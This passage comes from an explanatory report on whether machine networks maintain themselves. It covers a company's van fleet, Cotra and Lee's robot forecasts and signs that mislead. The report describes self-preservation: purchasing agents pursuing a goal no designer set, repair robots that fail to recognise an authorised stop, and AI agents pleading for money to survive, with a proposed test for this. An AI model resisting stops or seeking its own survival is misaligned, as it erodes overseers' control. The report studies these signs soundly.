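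The fleet scores high on this measure because software handles both sides of the sale for 80% of its purchases. But people own all the suppliers, and each payment has a name on it.

### The verdict on the fleet

The fleet doesn't maintain itself, because it makes none of its own batteries and half of it would stop within two weeks without remote helpers. Its purchasing agents had a goal that no designer specified, but the fleet as a whole did not. Oversight was weak in places, and the company still has to teach its repair robots to recognise an authorised stop. The company had not lost control, because it could trace the spending, stop nearly all the vans and remove the goal by changing the model.

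Part of this conclusion would be wrong if the stocks climbed back to 100 under the new model. Something else in the network would then be restoring them, perhaps a discount that led suppliers' agents to push for larger orders. The company would have to look for a goal, or at least a pressure, that belonged to no single agent.

### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Cotra and Lee mostly agreed on what they would watch over the next two to three years. Both would follow the number of humanoid robots and how well they work. Cotra would also like a graph of how fast robot hands are improving. She wants to know whether nobody knows how to build a great hand, or whether someone could build one for $100 million, which would mean that good hands are possible but not yet profitable. If general-purpose control software stagnated completely, she would forecast a later date for the robot route.

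Lee particularly emphasizes cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would count against his forecast even if their hands were still clumsy.

Cotra and Lee disagree about what to conclude if specialised robots spread quickly while humanoids remain rare. Cotra would take robots of any kind doing more of the steps in producing chips and power as a sign that her forecast was on track. Lee would take the spread of specialised robots without humanoids as a sign that people will keep an essential role. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to check whether the work left for people was shrinking towards nothing or levelling off at a few per cent.

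Lee's first sign may already be appearing. By one count, shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 were nearly 300% higher than a year earlier (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). But shipment figures don't measure how long the robots last or what they cost to repair, which Lee most wants to know.

None of these signs would warn of Cotra's other route, in which very intelligent systems invent tiny self-copying machines. She set that route aside when she listed what to watch.

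### Signs that mislead

Rapid growth is the easiest sign to misread. Waymo plans to make its fleet five times as large, but people will buy the cars. Growth in payments can be even weaker evidence. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments they studied could be reproduced for about $356,000 in transaction fees.

Money that keeps circulating doesn't by itself show that a network is maintaining itself. In one case Ling and colleagues traced, somebody spread $10,000 among 337 wallets, which made more than 31 million payments into a central wallet. That wallet took in about $416,000 and sent 98% of it back to the funder, so the same money went round about 40 times. The loop maintained no servers and would have ended whenever the funder lost interest.

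Machines can also be busy without a customer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. But a taxi has to drive empty to reach its next passenger, and the fleet completed more than 1.5 million rides there in September.

Long uptime may show only that people maintain the system well. A server that has run for ten years has probably had several disks replaced, so an observer would need to find out who made and fitted the new ones. The OpenLife agents kept running for weeks after their money should have run out because the researchers gave them an allowance.

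An agent's plea for its life can be moving, but it can also be a false positive. If the prompt tells an agent that it will die when its budget runs out, we would expect a model trained on human writing to plead for money. A tester could run 100 copies with that line in the prompt and 100 without it. If 80 of the first group plead and only five of the second, the prompt explains most of the pleading. The five that plead without the line may still be imitating stories about machines that fear death, so the tester should also check whether they sacrifice anything to survive, such as giving up a reward in exchange for a backup.
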